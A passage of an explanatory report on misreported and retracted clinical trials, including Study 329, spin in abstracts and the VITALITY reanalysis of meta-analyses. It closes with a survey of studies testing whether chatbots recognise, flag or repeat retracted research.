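Healy, a psychiatrist who helped reanalyse the trial and has long criticised GSK, writes that the company told the FDA in 2002 that this trial and two others in young people were negative. If so, the regulator and the journal's readers received opposite accounts of the same data. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US criminal and civil charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents. The government also alleged that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial.

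Le Noury, Jureidini, Healy and colleagues published the reanalysis in *The BMJ* in 2015, under a scheme in which independent researchers republish trials they believe were misreported. They worked from the original plan and about 77,000 pages of anonymised case reports, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides* (2026). Hamilton scores fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that was not significant. Paroxetine did not do significantly better on any other outcome named in the plan either, so the four successful measures in the 2001 paper must have come from outside the plan.

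The reanalysis changed the findings on harm more sharply. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, the team obtained original case forms for 34% of the patients and reclassified some side effects. The team judged that events the company had coded as mood changes were suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and it found a clinically significant increase in such events with paroxetine. Someone who had read only the 2001 abstract would not have known about this increase.

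The reanalysis has limits. Its team included prominent critics of the drug, one of whom had been an expert witness against the company, and judgements about side effects are partly subjective. The 1.6-point difference wasn't significant, but a small benefit is still possible. Later evidence on other drugs is similarly uncertain. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, found no significant advantage over placebo for any of the three modern antidepressants in their main analysis, though the data were compatible with small benefits. They rated Study 329 at high risk of bias because of the reanalysis and concerns about selective reporting, a rating that depended on documents most reviewers of most trials never see.

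*Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026) reports that critics formally asked the journal to retract the paper in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023. Murgatroyd is a lawyer who has represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil. In September 2025 he sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, and later that month the journal attached its formal warning, an expression of concern. The notice mentions "concerns that have been raised about the article" but doesn't specify them.

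A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports. The ruling depended on whether Murgatroyd had the right to sue under a consumer protection law, and didn't address the paper's accuracy. In July Healy wrote that Murgatroyd was preparing another suit. By early December the expression of concern was still in place, and the journal had not retracted the paper.

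Software that checks only for retractions would therefore not flag the paper, which other papers have cited 451 times. Even a chatbot that retrieved the expression of concern would need the reanalysis to identify what was wrong.

A journal retracted a paper on a trial of Amgen's drug Tavneos after findings by the FDA, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*, so Healy's claim that journals never retract company papers is too sweeping. Such retractions still seem uncommon. Few of the retracted trials described earlier were industry-funded, which could mean that company trials contain less fabrication or that journals hesitate to retract them.

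### Spin

Spin is wording that makes a trial's results sound more favourable than its data show. This invented abstract is a typical example:

> **Results:** At 12 weeks, pain scores had fallen by 21 points with drug X and 18 points with placebo (difference 3 points, 95% CI −1 to 7; p = 0.14). Patients taking drug X reported significantly better sleep (p = 0.03).
>
> **Conclusion:** Drug X reduces pain and improves sleep in adults with chronic back pain, and is a promising new treatment option.

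If pain was the main outcome, the abstract's conclusion is misleading even if every number is accurate. Pain fell in people who took the drug, but it fell almost as much in people who took the placebo. The sleep result may be one of many that the researchers tested. A fair conclusion would be that drug X did not reduce pain significantly more than placebo, and that the apparent benefit for sleep needs another trial. Someone who reads the results closely can work this out, but a summary based on the abstract's last sentence will repeat the error. In more severe cases, the abstract leaves out the main result.

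Spin is common in reports of trials whose main outcome isn't significant. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 such trials, all published in December 2006, and found spin in 18% of the titles, 38% of the abstracts' results sections, 58% of the abstracts' conclusions and 50% of the full articles' conclusions. Jellison, Roberts and colleagues later examined 116 such trials in psychiatry and psychology journals and found spin in 56% of the abstracts. These rates don't apply to trials with a positive main outcome, where there is less reason to use flattering language.

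Spin also comes from academic researchers, who want to publish in good journals and win grants. Jellison and colleagues found no association between industry funding and spin, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. However, the Cochrane review found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-funded studies than in other studies (relative risk 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

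*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent animal studies reported larger effects than industry-funded ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal data, which might explain the smaller effects in industry-funded studies. Yet those studies reached favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28 for independent studies. That difference could be due to chance, but it shows why a reader should compare a study's wording with its numbers.

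Such disputes also arise over newer trials. *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, published by Kennedy in November 2026, describes major discrepancies between the FDA's analysis of a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity and the positive account in a leading psychiatry journal. Kennedy, a physician, reported spending more than 200 hours on the FDA's files, the trial documents and legal filings. Few readers could do that for every drug, and a chatbot could do it only if it had access to the files and looked for them.

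### The case for company trials

Company-funded trials also have strengths. In the sample Hughes and colleagues studied, they were more often double-blind, which matters most for outcomes that depend on a person's judgement, such as pain or mood. They were slightly smaller than the other trials (a median of 557 participants against 648), but still large by the standards of most medical research. Companies had also posted results in the main US trial register for 78% of their registered trials, compared with 41% for other funders. Siena and colleagues found that full protocols were shared more often for trials funded only by industry (92% against 72%), although the data almost never were.

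Company trials in the three journals had positive main results 82% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest. Part of that gap may be legitimate. A large trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a company has reason to drop weak drugs before running one. Suppose that 60% of the drugs in company trials work, compared with 40% in other trials, and that every trial has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Then 50% of the company trials would be positive and 35% of the others, even without bias. Of those positive results, 96% would be true for the company trials and 91% for the others.

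Oostrom's comparison shows that the choice of drug can't fully explain companies' higher success rate, at least in psychiatry. Still, that higher rate is not in itself a reason to distrust a particular result. Hughes and colleagues argue that readers should judge a trial by its methods instead of its funder. That is sound advice for a single trial, but it doesn't solve the problem of unpublished trials, and their study included only published ones.

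It is better to allow for missing trials and limit claims to the comparison each trial made than to ignore company-funded research. Ignoring it would remove 409 of the 600 most-cited trials and leave almost no evidence for many new drugs. A company trial that shows a drug works better than placebo can be good evidence of that, even if nobody has tested the drug against the standard treatment.

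## Why retracted papers stay in use

Journals usually leave a retracted paper online with a notice attached. Researchers often keep citing the paper, and the reviews and guidelines that relied on it seldom change.

### How a journal retracts a paper

Most retractions begin when someone notices a problem, such as a duplicated image or a table of impossible numbers, and reports it to the journal or posts about it online. An editor asks the authors to explain and may request the raw data. If the editor suspects misconduct, the authors' university may also investigate. If the editor decides the findings are unreliable, the journal publishes a retraction notice, links it to the article and marks the article as retracted. Databases that index the article then have to update their own records. Journals initiated 85% of the 1,330 trial retractions that Xu and colleagues studied, and authors initiated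 only 9%.

Journals have two options milder than retraction. A correction fixes an error that leaves the main findings standing. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, fixed such errors in their own report on corrections and retractions. Some references gave the wrong first names for authors, so the release moved from 19 to 24 November while staff checked every citation (*Statement on Publication of New Report*, 2026). An expression of concern warns readers about a possible problem that the journal hasn't resolved. It can be a temporary step during an investigation or stay in place indefinitely, as it may for Study 329.

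Retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to *NASEM urges academic journals to correct errors faster* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese news story about the National Academies report. A quarter of the retracted trials had been in print for more than seven years before they were retracted. Retraction Watch lists a paper on stents that a BMJ Group journal retracted nine years after a journalist raised concerns.

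Journals seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay is their fault. Xu and colleagues cite one estimate of 22.1 months from a complaint to the first correction. The National Academies committee wants editors to finish most reviews of a single paper within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. Existing industry guidelines call only for a prompt response.

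The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, a summary of the report, also recommends that journals publish interim notices while they investigate, and that editors assess a paper's reliability separately from any misconduct inquiry. A university's inquiry can take years because it has to establish who did what and whether they meant to, but an editor may be able to see much sooner that the data are unreliable.

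### How many papers journals retract

Retraction Watch reported more than 55,000 retractions in its database in February 2025 (*Weekend reads*, 2025) and over 66,000 by the summer of 2026. These are still a tiny share of all papers. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 retractions per 10,000 papers, and an annual rate that passed 0.2% (20 per 10,000) in 2022.

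The yearly number of retractions rises and falls with mass retractions. The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates* shows a peak of almost 8,000 retractions in health and basic life science in 2023, when the publisher Hindawi withdrew papers in bulk. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, a report from an open retraction database, counts 6,844 retraction notices across all fields in 2025, 18.5% fewer than in 2024. The report suggests that mass retractions had inflated the 2024 figure and that databases may not yet include every retraction from 2025, so the fall doesn't show that papers became more reliable.

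Many of these mass retractions involve paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers or places on their author lists. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI sorted the retractions of 2025 by their most serious problem. Paper mills and compromised peer review, in which dishonest editors or reviewers let papers through, accounted for 43%. Manipulated or irrelevant citations accounted for 23%, and manipulated images or data for 15%. These percentages depend partly on judgement, because most of the papers had several problems.

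A paper mill can place hundreds of papers in one journal before anyone notices. The journal *Bioengineered* began investigating a suspicious spike in submissions in 2021. Its publisher marked more than 1,000 articles as under investigation in 2025, and the journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Readers and web crawlers had years to collect those articles before any warning appeared.

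Paper mills are a smaller part of the problem for clinical trials, as far as anyone has detected. Xu and colleagues found that Retraction Watch had linked 172 of the 1,330 retracted trials (12.9%) to mills.

### Why researchers keep citing retracted papers

Researchers who cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, since a manuscript can take months to reach print, but that can't explain citations made many years later.

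Many authors never see the retraction notice. A PDF saved before the retraction doesn't change, and a copy in a university repository may stay unmarked too. Authors also copy references from older papers without visiting the journal's page, so a citation can pass from paper to paper after the original has been retracted.

Databases that should flag retracted papers have often had inconsistent records of them. When Retraction Watch began planning its database around 2014, its staff saw that many retractions were missing from PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus, the main indexes researchers search. Many were also missing from Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for papers.

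The Retraction Watch Database is now part of Crossref, but software can still miss a retraction that a publisher has registered with Crossref. *Retracted articles* (2026), a forum post by a user of the reference manager Zotero, describes a single case. The publisher had registered the paper's retraction on 1 December 2025, but about four months later Zotero still showed no warning. The user suspected that Zotero relied only on the Retraction Watch list, which didn't yet include the paper.

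According to Retraction Watch, just over 400 US patents also cite retracted papers. Systematic reviewers use them too, even though they are supposed to examine every study closely. Xu and colleagues found 847 reviews that had pooled retracted trials, and 324 of these reviews (38.3%) came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of the trials. A routine check could have caught most of these cases. The other 523 reviews appeared before any of their trials was retracted, so only a later update could correct them.

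### What happens when the trials are removed

The VITALITY study, by Xu and colleagues, measured how much the retracted trials had affected meta-analyses. The team searched for every systematic review that cited one of the 1,330 trials and kept those that had included its data in a meta-analysis. They found that 4,095 meta-analyses had used data from 312 of the trials, about a quarter. The researchers tried to reproduce each published result from the reported data and succeeded for 3,902 of them. They then repeated the calculations with the same methods but without the retracted trials.

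| Effect of removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% (6.8 to 10.1) |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2 to 17.9) |
| Either of these | 20.6% (18.5 to 22.8) |
| Both of these | 3.9% (2.5 to 5.2) |
| Size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% (13.5 to 17.9) |

The percentages account for how one retracted trial can affect many meta-analyses. In about four out of five cases, then, the result kept its direction and stayed on the same side of the significance threshold.

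Small meta-analyses were more easily changed by a single bad trial. Suppose five equally large trials test a diet pill, each with a standard error of 1 kg. Four honest trials show an average loss of 0.5 kg, and a fabricated one reports 7 kg. The pooled loss is 1.8 kg with a standard error of 0.45 kg, which is statistically significant. Without the fabricated trial, the pooled loss is 0.5 kg with a standard error of 0.5 kg, which is not significant. With 19 honest trials averaging the same loss, the fabricated one would raise the pooled loss only from 0.5 kg to about 0.8 kg, and the result would be significant with or without it.

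In VITALITY, the odds that removing retracted trials would reverse the effect were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of 10 trials as for one of 20 or more. The typical affected meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its studies. But 205 of the 4,095 contained only retracted trials, so removing them left no evidence. Results on side effects reversed more often than results on benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because fewer trials report side effects and the events are rarer. Retracted trials may therefore be more likely to distort a chatbot's claim that a drug is safe than its claim that the drug works.

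Removing any trial, even a sound one, leaves less data and can push a borderline result across the significance threshold, so these figures don't show how many of the original results were wrong. Where the retracted trials had known data problems, 15.7% of meta-analyses changed in significance, almost the same as the 16.0% overall. If false data were driving the changes, the difference would probably be larger. VITALITY didn't remove randomly chosen sound trials from the same meta-analyses, which would have given a useful comparison.

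In a smaller study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) looked only at reviews in 25 leading general medical journals. They found 50 reviews that had pooled retracted studies and recalculated 166 meta-analyses without those studies. According to a summary by CRESS, a Paris research centre that took part, statistical significance changed in 11%, and the effect changed by at least half in 19%. Yet 96% of the new estimates fell within the original confidence intervals. This is possible because a small, uncertain effect can halve and still be well within its original margin of error.

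The team also found that in 68% of the 50 reviews, the abstract contained a number that was no longer correct. In seven reviews (14%), the change would have altered the clinical meaning. The second figure matters more to patients and suggests that most contaminated reviews in top journals still give roughly the right advice.

### From reviews to guidelines

Xu and colleagues called a review substantially distorted if removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of an effect and at least one of the two results, before or after removal, was statistically significant. Sixty-eight reviews met this definition, including 19 from Cochrane, whose reviews have a reputation for rigour. Of the 157 guideline documents that used evidence from these reviews, 89 were clinical practice guidelines and most of the rest were consensus or position statements.

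Citing a distorted review doesn't always distort a guideline's advice. One of the 68, a Cochrane review of drugs for nausea after surgery, had pooled 19 trials and found more nausea with droperidol than with granisetron. After the retractions, only three trials remained and the difference disappeared. A 2014 American guideline cited the review but didn't use that comparison. The review had also compared dizziness with droperidol and with placebo, using eight trials, and journals retracted all eight. The guideline called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established" and referred to "valid meta-analyses", so this missing evidence was relevant to its advice. The retractions remove this part of the support for droperidol's safety, but they don't show that the drug is unsafe.

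Retracted trials can hide a difference between treatments as well as create one. A review of fertility treatments pooled four trials and found no significant difference between letrozole and clomiphene in the number of dominant follicles, the ones likely to release an egg. Without the one retracted trial, letrozole produced slightly but significantly more. A 2019 Canadian guideline had used the review in advising that drugs of letrozole's type offered no benefit over clomiphene. The advice might still be right, since follicle count is a surrogate outcome and more follicles may not lead to more births.

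*Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials* (He, Zhai and Zhang, 2025), a letter responding to VITALITY, argues that guideline panels weigh many sources and may give little weight to a single flawed study. This is a fair reason not to treat all 157 documents as wrong, and nobody has established how many of their recommendations would change without the retracted trials. The count also misses some affected guidelines, because the search covered only documents in English and didn't look for guidelines that relied directly on a retracted trial.

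VITALITY reports that each retracted trial reaches about three reviews and each review about three guidelines, but these averages are easy to misread. The first covers only the 312 trials that reviewers had pooled. The second comes from the 68 distorted reviews, and 157 guidelines divided by 68 reviews is closer to two.

### Alerting the authors

Avenell, Bolland and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of the obvious remedy, which is to tell people that a trial they used has been retracted. They identified 88 reviews and guidelines that cited any of 27 retracted trials, and judged that the findings of 45 would probably change if the retracted trials were removed. They e-mailed the authors up to three times, and randomly varied whether co-authors and the journal's editor also received the message.

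About half of the publications' authors replied. Writing to three authors instead of one produced more replies, but including the editor made no clear difference. A year later, only nine of the 88 publications had carried a notice about the problem. Researchers have little to gain from reopening their old reviews, and those whose findings were likely to change were no more likely than the others to act. Xu and colleagues likewise found that most of the reviews they studied had never been corrected.

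### Retracted papers and false findings

A retraction doesn't always mean a finding is false. Data problems contributed to 70.8% of the trial retractions, and almost 30% had only other recorded reasons. A journal may retract a paper over disputed authorship, missing ethics approval or faked peer review, and the result could still be correct. Readers often can't tell which reason applies. According to MDPI's analysis, publishers sometimes keep retraction notices vague to avoid legal claims.

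It would still be unwise to rely on papers that nobody has properly reviewed. Their findings may be true, but readers have one less reason to believe them. A chatbot could reasonably stop citing such a paper without concluding that the treatment fails, particularly if other trials support the treatment.

Most false findings are never retracted. Journals have no reason to withdraw an honest trial that got a positive result by chance. About half of the social science claims in the SCORE project failed to replicate, while journals retract at most a few papers in a thousand. Many fabricated papers also remain in circulation. *Fraudulent Scientific Papers Are Rapidly Increasing, Study Finds* (Currier, 2025) quotes a New York Times article that describes how the researcher Anna Abalkina traced the output of paper mills in Russia, Iran and other countries and found thousands of their papers in print.

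### What stays in a model's training data

If a developer removes all 1,330 retracted trials from a training corpus, the 847 reviews that pooled them remain, as do the 157 guideline documents and any news coverage. A model trained on this corpus can learn that droperidol causes more nausea than granisetron without being trained on a single retracted paper. It may learn the claim more firmly from a review than from the trials, since other documents tend to repeat a review's conclusion.

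If the developer deletes the retraction notices along with the papers, the model loses the explanation of what was wrong, but the claims remain in other texts. Keeping the notices, and any articles that discuss them, would at least give the model a chance to learn that the evidence had been discredited.

Retrieval runs into the same difficulty, because the reviews and guidelines usually carry no warning. A chatbot would have to identify the trials behind a recommendation, check each one, and recalculate the result without any retracted trials. VITALITY shows that this is possible when reviews report each trial's numbers, since the team could reproduce 95% of the eligible meta-analyses. Extracting the data took 60 trained student volunteers, and the team had to exclude reviews that didn't report their trials individually.

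## What chatbots say about retracted papers

Since 2024, several teams have tested chatbots on retracted papers. In one test, a model never mentioned a retraction, while in another, ChatGPT gave a warning with most of the retracted papers it used. The results vary this much partly because the tests measured different things.

A chatbot may respond to questions related to the retracted vinegar trial in several ways. When asked, it may confirm that the journal retracted the trial. It may mention the retraction unprompted when summarizing the research. It may also repeat the trial's claim that vinegar causes large weight losses, or recommend drinking vinegar. A chatbot that does well in one of these respects may do badly in another. For example, a chatbot that has no information about the trial can't warn anyone about it but is also less likely to repeat its result, while one that can confirm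 the retraction when asked may not bring it up otherwise.

### Asking about a retraction directly

Thelwall asked three open models whether each of 161 papers had been retracted. He ran the models offline, so they could rely only on their weights. Journals had retracted all the papers before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, and the papers had attracted heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. For each paper, he gave the models the title and abstract and asked for a yes or no, a reason, and a copy of the retraction notice.

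OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). In the other 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the paper hadn't been retracted. The correct answers weren't lucky guesses, because all three models recognised the same 14 papers, and independent guesses at the same rates would be expected to overlap on fewer than one. But the models often got the reasons wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to data fabrication, while the journal's notice cited inaccurate reporting of the materials, measurements and data processing.

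The models may be able to recognize more retracted papers than their answers suggest, because the prompt instructed them to answer "from its title and abstract". Many replied that the text contained no sign of a retraction. They may have checked only that text and not used what they had learned in training.

Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 sound papers from eight journals published by MDPI. The models wrongly reported a retraction 55 times when given the full text and 28 times when given only the title and abstract. They gave no usable answer in nearly half of the full-text cases. Among usable answers, the error rate was 0.11% for full texts and about 0.06% for titles and abstracts.

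Even these low rates matter because retractions are also rare. Suppose a researcher uses such a model to check the titles and abstracts of 100,000 papers, including 200 retracted ones. At the average rates in Thelwall's tests, the model would correctly flag about 30 papers and wrongly flag about 57. It would miss 170 retractions, and two out of three of its warnings would be wrong. A wrong warning can also look convincing. For one sound paper in *Fractal and Fractional*, a model made up an entire retraction notice that named a different journal and alleged plagiarism.

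The models can't reliably identify bad papers themselves. When Thelwall asked whether the MDPI papers contained clear errors in their methods, the models reported errors in 58% to nearly 100% of papers, depending on the model and the journal. He checked 30 papers and found that some of the reported errors were wrong or trivial, and that only two papers had plausible problems.

In April 2025, Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked each one to identify the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Fifty were the most-cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has more retractions than anyone else. Another 50 were his most-cited unretracted papers, and the other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt. Retraction Watch doesn't report which of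 the chatbots could search the web.

On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. Each chatbot therefore averaged fewer than 25 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones. The higher error rate for Boldt's own papers suggests that the chatbots relied partly on his reputation, and reputation would be little help with authors who have only one retraction.

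When the team retested seven of the chatbots in July, the chatbots now called some papers "worth double-checking". Metze considers this warning useless in practice. It could help an author who then looked the paper up, but only if chatbots gave it more often for retracted papers than for sound ones. Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might well ask a chatbot to check a reference list.

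### Mentioning a retraction unprompted

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the quality of 217 papers from their titles and abstracts, a task in which a retraction ought to matter. They ran the test in September 2024 through OpenAI's programming interface, without web search, and submitted each paper 30 times. In *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Khedkar quotes Thelwall as saying that they didn't ask about retraction directly "because that's not what a user would do".

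None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. The model scored the papers on the scale of the UK's national research assessment, on which 3 means internationally excellent and 4 means world leading. 73% of the papers averaged between 3 and 4. The reports on the 27 lowest-scoring papers mostly criticised them for weak methods or a lack of novelty. In five cases they called the topic controversial, but they never gave the reason for the retraction.

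The training cutoff explains very little of this. GPT-4o mini's training data ends on 1 October 2023, and only eight of the 217 papers faced their first serious criticism after that date.

For some of the papers, though, it was reasonable not to mention a retraction. When the team checked the papers in August 2024, 144 had retraction notices and nine had been withdrawn. Journals had retracted and republished another 26, corrected 12, and attached expressions of concern to 16. Eleven had faced criticism only elsewhere, such as on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. Still, the 144 papers with retraction notices account for more than 4,000 of the reports, none of which mentioned the retraction.

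Models seem able to use a retraction notice in the text they are given, but they are much worse at connecting an unmarked abstract with a notice from their training data. For two further papers in the study, the team mistakenly submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract, and the model gave them average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the minimum. A notice describes little research, which may itself have lowered the scores. But in Thelwall's later test, three of the MDPI papers turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the three models recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers when given the full texts.

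The Swiss research magazine Horizons reported mixed reactions to the 2025 study. Elizabeth-Marie Helms, a librarian at Indiana University, asked what a retraction could be to a language model "but another token". Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist in Berlin, was not convinced by the method and blamed the scientific system, since people also struggle to find out whether a paper has been retracted. Her point applies more to obscure papers than to those in the study, most of which had a public notice and wide publicity.

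### Questions written from a retracted paper

A team that includes Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, wrote questions based on retracted papers. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes the first of these tests, in which ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, answered questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Five answers referred to retracted papers and three of those advised caution, so two of the 21 answers used a retracted paper without a warning. The other 16 don't prove that ChatGPT deliberately avoided the retracted papers, because it may have found other papers instead.

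For the second test, reported in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 one question about each. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question beginning "Which study concludes that…". They don't state in their methods section whether the chatbots could search the web, although ChatGPT supplied links in some answers.

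| | ChatGPT-4o | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that used a retracted paper | 74 | 69 | 1 |
| Answers that mentioned the retraction | 46 | 32 | 0 |
| Answers with an invented reference | 5 | 15 | 82 |

One sentence of the paper gives the number of Grok 3 answers based on retracted papers as 53, but the results table lists 69. The table must be correct, because the team also reports that ChatGPT and Grok 3 had 59 such papers in common, which is more than 53. The text also gives 47 warnings for ChatGPT, while the table lists 46.

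The question asks for a particular study, so naming the retracted paper is correct if the answer also includes a warning. ChatGPT omitted the warning in 28 of the 74 answers, and Grok 3 omitted it in 37 of 69. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers.

The researchers also asked about 20 papers that journals had not retracted, and no chatbot mistook any of them for a retracted one. ChatGPT and Grok 3 identified most of these papers, while DeepSeek invented a reference every time. So DeepSeek's count in the main test was low because it couldn't find papers in general. Any audit that counts only how often a chatbot uses retracted work will give a good score to a chatbot that can't find real papers.

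These questions can't show how often retracted papers turn up in ordinary use, because they repeat a paper's conclusion, which makes that paper easy to find. Someone who asks which treatments help with a brain tumour might never see a particular retracted stem cell paper, because thousands of others are relevant. The tests are better suited to measuring how often a chatbot warns the reader once it has found a retracted paper.

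### A simulated literature search

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, May 2026) tested the free versions of nine AI tools on 15 retracted papers, mostly medical, between June and September 2025. The researchers followed the steps of someone exploring a new topic. For each paper, they asked for an overview of research on its keywords, a list of relevant articles, and a summary of the paper itself. They then asked whether it had been retracted, and why. They asked each tool every question twice.

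| | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers that appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose rating changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |

None of the other three tools, which are marketed for research, got all five answers right for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues assessed OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for health professionals, separately because it covers only health care and returned data for only some of the papers. It did well on topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers, so a clinician who asked it about a particular paper could have been falsely reassured.

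The scoring was strict. One wrong answer in five counted against the whole set, and a chatbot that called a paper "heavily criticized" without using the word "retracted" got no credit. The overview scores are more lenient, because a chatbot could do well by failing to find the retracted paper. The team later tested the tools on sound papers for comparison, and they found the right paper in up to 90% of cases, but the tools had been updated by then. The ranking of the chatbots is also uncertain because the test used only 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 and Copilot were four papers apart on the first measure, and Copilot was slightly ahead on the second.

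ChatGPT 4 generated the keywords for papers that lacked them, which may have helped the two ChatGPT versions or made retracted papers easier for them to find. When the team had other chatbots choose keywords for comparison, the lists overlapped by 68% to 78%.

### Repeating the claims

A chatbot can spread a retracted finding without naming the paper. To test this, Thelwall and colleagues extracted 61 claims, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", from the retracted papers in their set and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

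| Answer | Share of the 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established, or not supported by research | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

The model therefore gave a broadly positive answer about two-thirds of the time, or 53% leaving out "partly true". It affirmed 12 of the claims in all ten attempts. It called five claims true at least once and unproven or untrue at least once, so the answer a person got on those claims depended on chance.

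Some of these answers may have been correct, since a retracted paper's claim can still be true. One paper in the set reported that lawns left unmown in May have more pollinators, which could easily be true despite the study's flaws. According to Thelwall and colleagues, most of the claims were difficult to check thoroughly, but at least one, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, was demonstrably false. The model affirmed it even though the species is based on a single forged fossil and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

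Without a comparison group, readers also cannot tell whether the retractions affected the model's answers. If the model affirmed 90% of similar claims from sound papers, affirming 66% of the retracted claims would mean that it had partly discounted them. If it affirmed 66% of both, it had made no distinction. A better test would match each retracted claim with one from a sound paper on the same topic and have experts judge both against the rest of the evidence.

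The model did better on well-known health controversies. It cast doubt on five claims in every attempt, and three of them concerned Covid-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model had either been trained on a lot of text about these topics or been given safeguards for them. In either case, the correction didn't have to come from a retraction notice. Widespread criticism of a claim may change a model's answers more than retracting the paper behind it.

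Republished papers are even harder to score. Agarwal and Ioannidis examined PREDIMED, a very influential trial of the Mediterranean diet. The journal retracted and republished the trial's paper in June 2018 because the researchers had seriously deviated from the protocol. The corrected version still reported fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths with the diet. PREDIMED was one of the 15 papers that Labenbacher and colleagues used. A chatbot that cites the 2013 version without mentioning the retraction has made a mistake about the paper, but its claim about the diet may be correct.

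### Recommending action

None of these tests asked a chatbot for personal advice and then checked whether a retracted paper had changed it. The test of 61 claims came closest, but it asked questions like "Is it true that green coffee extract reduces obesity?" rather than "Should I take it?" A chatbot might call the claim plausible and still advise against the supplement, because its training has made it cautious about medical advice. Or it might recommend a treatment based on a review that pooled retracted trials, without citing any of those trials.

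| Test | Knows the status when asked | Mentions it unprompted | Repeats the claim | Recommends action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall, 161 papers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Metze's list of 132 references | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thelwall and colleagues, quality ratings | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thelwall and colleagues, 61 claims | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gu's 21 imaging papers | No | Yes | Partly | No |
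| Yao and colleagues, 93 stem cell papers | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Labenbacher and colleagues, 15 papers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

"Partly" means that a chatbot's answer could pass on a paper's findings, but the researchers didn't score whether it endorsed them as true.

The meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated would be a good starting point for testing chatbots' advice. Researchers could choose treatment questions on which the pooled result changed when retracted trials were removed, ask chatbots about them as a patient or doctor would, and compare the advice with both versions of the evidence. Questions on which the result didn't change would serve as controls. This test would also detect errors that reach a chatbot through reviews and guidelines, which tests based on individual papers mostly miss.

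### Famous papers and ordinary ones

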